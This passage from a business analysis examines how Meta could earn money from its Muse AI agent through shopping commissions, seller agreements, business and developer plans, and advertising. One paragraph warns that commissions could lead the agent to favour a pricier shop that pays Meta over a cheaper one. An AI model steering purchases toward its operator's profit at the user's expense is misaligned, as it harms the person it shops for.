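| 10% | $20 | 32 million | 1.1 |

Two $200 orders a month is a lot for the average account when only a quarter of account holders use Muse on a given day. But it is easier to imagine than every account holder paying $20 a month for the agent, because most people already buy things and Meta only has to persuade them to do it through Muse.

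The commission could also pay for the free plan. Under the earlier assumptions about tokens and the virtual machine, a light free user costs Meta about $10 a month, which a 5% commission on one $200 order would cover. At 2%, the user would have to place two or three such orders a month for Meta to break even.

Zuckerberg has a much higher target. He told analysts that Meta's apps earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user and that he expected Muse to earn more over time because of the shopping. If "several hundreds" means $300, Meta would need $6,000 of purchases a year from each user at 5%, or 30 orders of $200. A person who uses Muse for birthday presents would not spend that much, but a family that books its holidays and buys its groceries through it might.

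A Power subscriber pays $240 a year, less than that $300, while a Maximum subscriber pays $1,200. The Maximum plan earns a lot per person, but if Zuckerberg wants a high average across many millions of users, most of the money would have to come from commissions.

Some of this income would also replace advertising revenue. Suppose a shop now pays Meta $8 in ads for each coat it sells. If the same customer sends Muse to buy the coat, the shop pays Meta a $10 commission. If the shop then cuts the $8 in ads, Meta gains $2 rather than $10, before paying for the agent's tokens.

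### Sellers can refuse

Meta can charge a commission only if it has an agreement with the seller or with a company that runs the seller's checkout. When Muse opens an ordinary shop's website and pays with a single-use card from Stripe, the shop receives a normal card payment and owes Meta nothing.

In September, Meta reached an agreement with Shopify, whose software runs online stores for other businesses. It lets Muse complete purchases across those stores through a version of Shopify's Shop Pay checkout built for agents (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*). A shared checkout could also make it easier to record which sales Muse brought in. Amazon, by contrast, blocked Muse from its retail site.

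Shopify's and Amazon's businesses help explain the difference. Shopify earns money when its merchants sell more, wherever the customer comes from. Amazon sells advertising on its own site and wants people to start their search there. If Muse picks the product, the shopper doesn't look at Amazon's sponsored results.

Smaller sellers have similar worries. A customer who visits a shop for a coat may also buy a scarf, but an agent sent for a coat will usually buy only the coat. The shop may also lose direct contact with the customer. In *Agentic AI*, Mousicos (2026) takes the success of Muse as a sign that consumers want agents to buy things for them, but warns that retailers may not want agents on their sites.

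The commission is worth paying only if Muse brings in enough extra sales, as Sunny K S also argues in *Meta's Muse AI*. Suppose a shop earns $60 on a $200 coat before any commission, and Muse places 100 orders. At 5%, the shop owes Meta $1,000. If half of those customers would have bought the coat anyway, the other 50 bring in $3,000 of extra profit, and the shop gains $2,000 after the commission. If only ten of the orders are extra sales, they bring in $600 and the shop loses $400.

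The shop breaks even if about 17 in 100 customers are new. It can't easily find out how many are new, because it doesn't know what people would have done without the agent. It could refuse orders from Muse for a month and see whether total sales fall, but that would be expensive for a small business.

On 7 October, *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* (Hutchinson, 2026) described Meta's efforts to ease sellers' concerns about how its agents access their websites. Two weeks later, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts that the company was working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol. It would define how a customer's agent communicates securely with a business's agent, so that Muse would not have to click through a website built for people.

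Such a standard should reassure sellers and lower Meta's costs, since Muse could request a coat's price and size in one message instead of reading ten web pages. Li expected businesses to adopt agents unevenly at first, with more joining once agents had proved safe.

A commission also gives Meta a financial interest in which shop its agent chooses. If one shop sells a vacuum cleaner for $190 and pays no commission, while another sells it for $200 and pays 5%, Meta earns $10 when the agent picks the shop that is worse for the user. Even if Meta never tells Muse to favour paying shops, the agent may pick them more often because their checkouts work better for it. Osmonbekov points out that Meta would gain influence over which sellers people discover and where they spend.

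### Plans for businesses

Sellers that want their own agent could also become paying customers. By late March, Meta's AI tools for businesses were handling 10 million conversations a week, up from 1 million at the start of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Business AI Handling 10 Million Weekly Conversations*. Most businesses used the tools on Meta's messaging apps for free, but Zuckerberg said in April that the company would work towards charging for them in the longer term.

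In September, Meta included a larger allowance for a WhatsApp customer-service agent in the most expensive Meta One plan. On the October call, Zuckerberg also described subscriptions for businesses that want extra features from the agent network.

Business subscriptions could matter more than consumer ones. At $499 a month, Meta would need about 430,000 business subscribers to bring in 1% of its quarterly revenue, compared with 10.8 million subscribers on Power. A business can also compare the price with the wages it would otherwise pay someone to answer messages. A shop that pays $20 an hour for this work would save money if a $499 agent replaced 25 hours of it a month.

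The business agents and Muse would make each other more useful. Zuckerberg described a future in which a customer's agent buys something by talking to the seller's agent. Meta could then earn a subscription from the seller, a commission on the sale and perhaps a subscription from the customer. Sellers might resent paying both a subscription and a commission, so Meta may have to include some commissions in the price of a business plan.

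### Selling models to developers

Meta doesn't need a consumer audience or agreements with shops to sell developers access to its models through an API. Developers who use the models heavily also bring in more money, whereas heavy use can make a subscriber unprofitable.

At the standard developer price, the thirty-step job used earlier costs 47 cents. To provide 1% of Meta's revenue, developers would have to buy the equivalent of about 1.4 billion such jobs a quarter, or 15 million a day. That is six a day for each of Muse's 2.5 million daily users.

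When Meta has no spare chips, a free user who runs six of these jobs a day takes up computing that developers would buy for about $85 a month. A Power subscription would replace less than a quarter of that amount, and even a 5% commission would match it only if the user bought $1,700 of goods a month. Meta would therefore earn more by selling the computing than by using it for a consumer agent.

Meta may still accept a lower return from Muse for a few years, because an agent that people trust with their shopping is harder for a rival to replace than a model that a developer can swap for another in an afternoon.

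### Muse and advertising

Muse could also help Meta's main business, advertising. If users connect the agent to their accounts on Meta's apps, the company can use it to personalise the content and advertising they see. However, Meta said at the launch that its advertising systems do not receive users' conversations with Muse.

Both statements can be true, because the personalisation could draw on a user's actions, such as a purchase or a saved recipe, rather than on the conversation in which the user asked for them. Few people would find that distinction reassuring. Someone who asks Muse for a pregnancy test and then sees ads for prams on Instagram will assume that Meta's advertising systems had access to the conversation, even if the ads were based only on the purchase.

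Shops could also send Meta's advertising systems data about purchases made through Muse, without Meta using the conversation. Many shops already send Meta purchase records to measure how well their ads work, and they could report orders from Muse in the same way.

Meta has a strong financial reason to want this information. If it made advertising 1% more valuable, Meta would earn about $630 million more a quarter. Without having to persuade anyone to pay for an agent, Meta would earn as much as it would from about 1.05 million subscribers at $199.99 a month.

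The August essay does not use the word "advertising" in its 6,542 words, according to PPC Land, an advertising trade publication. Advertising had brought Meta $59.36 billion in the previous quarter. The essay promises privacy and compares the protection of an agent's data to encryption on WhatsApp.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, called such an agent "a hard sell" for a company whose core business is advertising. In 2018, Facebook acknowledged that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. People who remember that may be reluctant to give another Meta product access to their email, and Muse can't do much for someone who doesn't connect any accounts.

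A commission fits better with the promise of privacy. Meta needs to know only that a sale took place and for how much, which the seller can report. If Meta encrypts each user's machine with a key that only the user holds, as it planned at launch, it could still collect commissions and subscriptions. But it would lose most of the conversations' value for training and advertising, so users or sellers would have to pay more of the cost.

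### Do subscriptions matter?

Sceptics first compare the plan with Meta's advertising business, whose quarterly revenue rose by almost $13 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. To match that increase, Meta would need 21.6 million subscribers at $199.99 a month, more than twice the number of people who had opened a Muse account. PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026) noted that the agent had topped the App Store rankings within ten days, but asked whether people would trust it and whether anyone would pay for it.

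Subscription revenue would be even smaller relative to Meta's capital spending, which the company expects to reach $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Meta spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter alone, almost double the figure of a year earlier, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The 1.1 million subscribers needed to provide 1% of revenue at $199.99 a month would pay about $2.6 billion a year, less than 2% of the capital spending expected in 2026.

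Muse should not be expected to pay for all of those data centres, because Meta also uses its computers to choose the posts and ads that people see. Its advertising business is growing quickly. Operating profit fell by 37% in the third quarter, mainly because of a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. Without that charge, it would have risen by about 11%. Free cash flow fell from $10.63 billion a year earlier to minus $2.12 billion, which is a strain, but Meta can afford to run an unprofitable agent for some time.

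A plan that brings in only 0.03% of revenue could still be worth offering if its heavy users would otherwise leave for a rival.

Meta responds to the doubts about both subscriptions and sellers by arguing that a large free network has to come first. If each of 10 million users placed one $200 order a month, they would spend $2 billion a month through Muse. A retailer could ignore an agent with a few thousand users, but would find it much harder to turn away that much business. As more sellers joined, the agent would become more useful and more people would sign up.

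Meta followed this approach with Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, all of which became very large before they earned much money. It works well when each additional user costs almost nothing to serve. Meta earns about $17 a quarter in advertising from each person who uses its apps daily, or less than $6 a month, which has been more than enough to keep a social network free.

A light Muse user at $10 a month would cost more than that. The $10 is only an estimate based on developer prices, but at that rate, a free agent for a billion light users would cost Meta $30 billion a quarter, almost half of its revenue. If the tenfold efficiency gain that Zuckerberg forecast applied to the whole cost, the bill would fall to $3 billion.

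On the October call, Evercore ISI analyst Mark Mahaney asked whether Meta could again build an audience before making money from it, given how much more an agent costs to run. Zuckerberg replied that Meta would work on making money "somewhat sooner" than usual because of the computing costs and because people were already shopping through Muse, though most users would still pay nothing.

Charging a commission early could slow the growth of the network by giving wary sellers one more reason to block the agent. Meta could keep the rate low until enough sellers have joined. But at a 2% rate, a light user who placed one $200 order a month would bring in $4 and cost Meta about $10, so Meta would lose more money as Muse became more popular.
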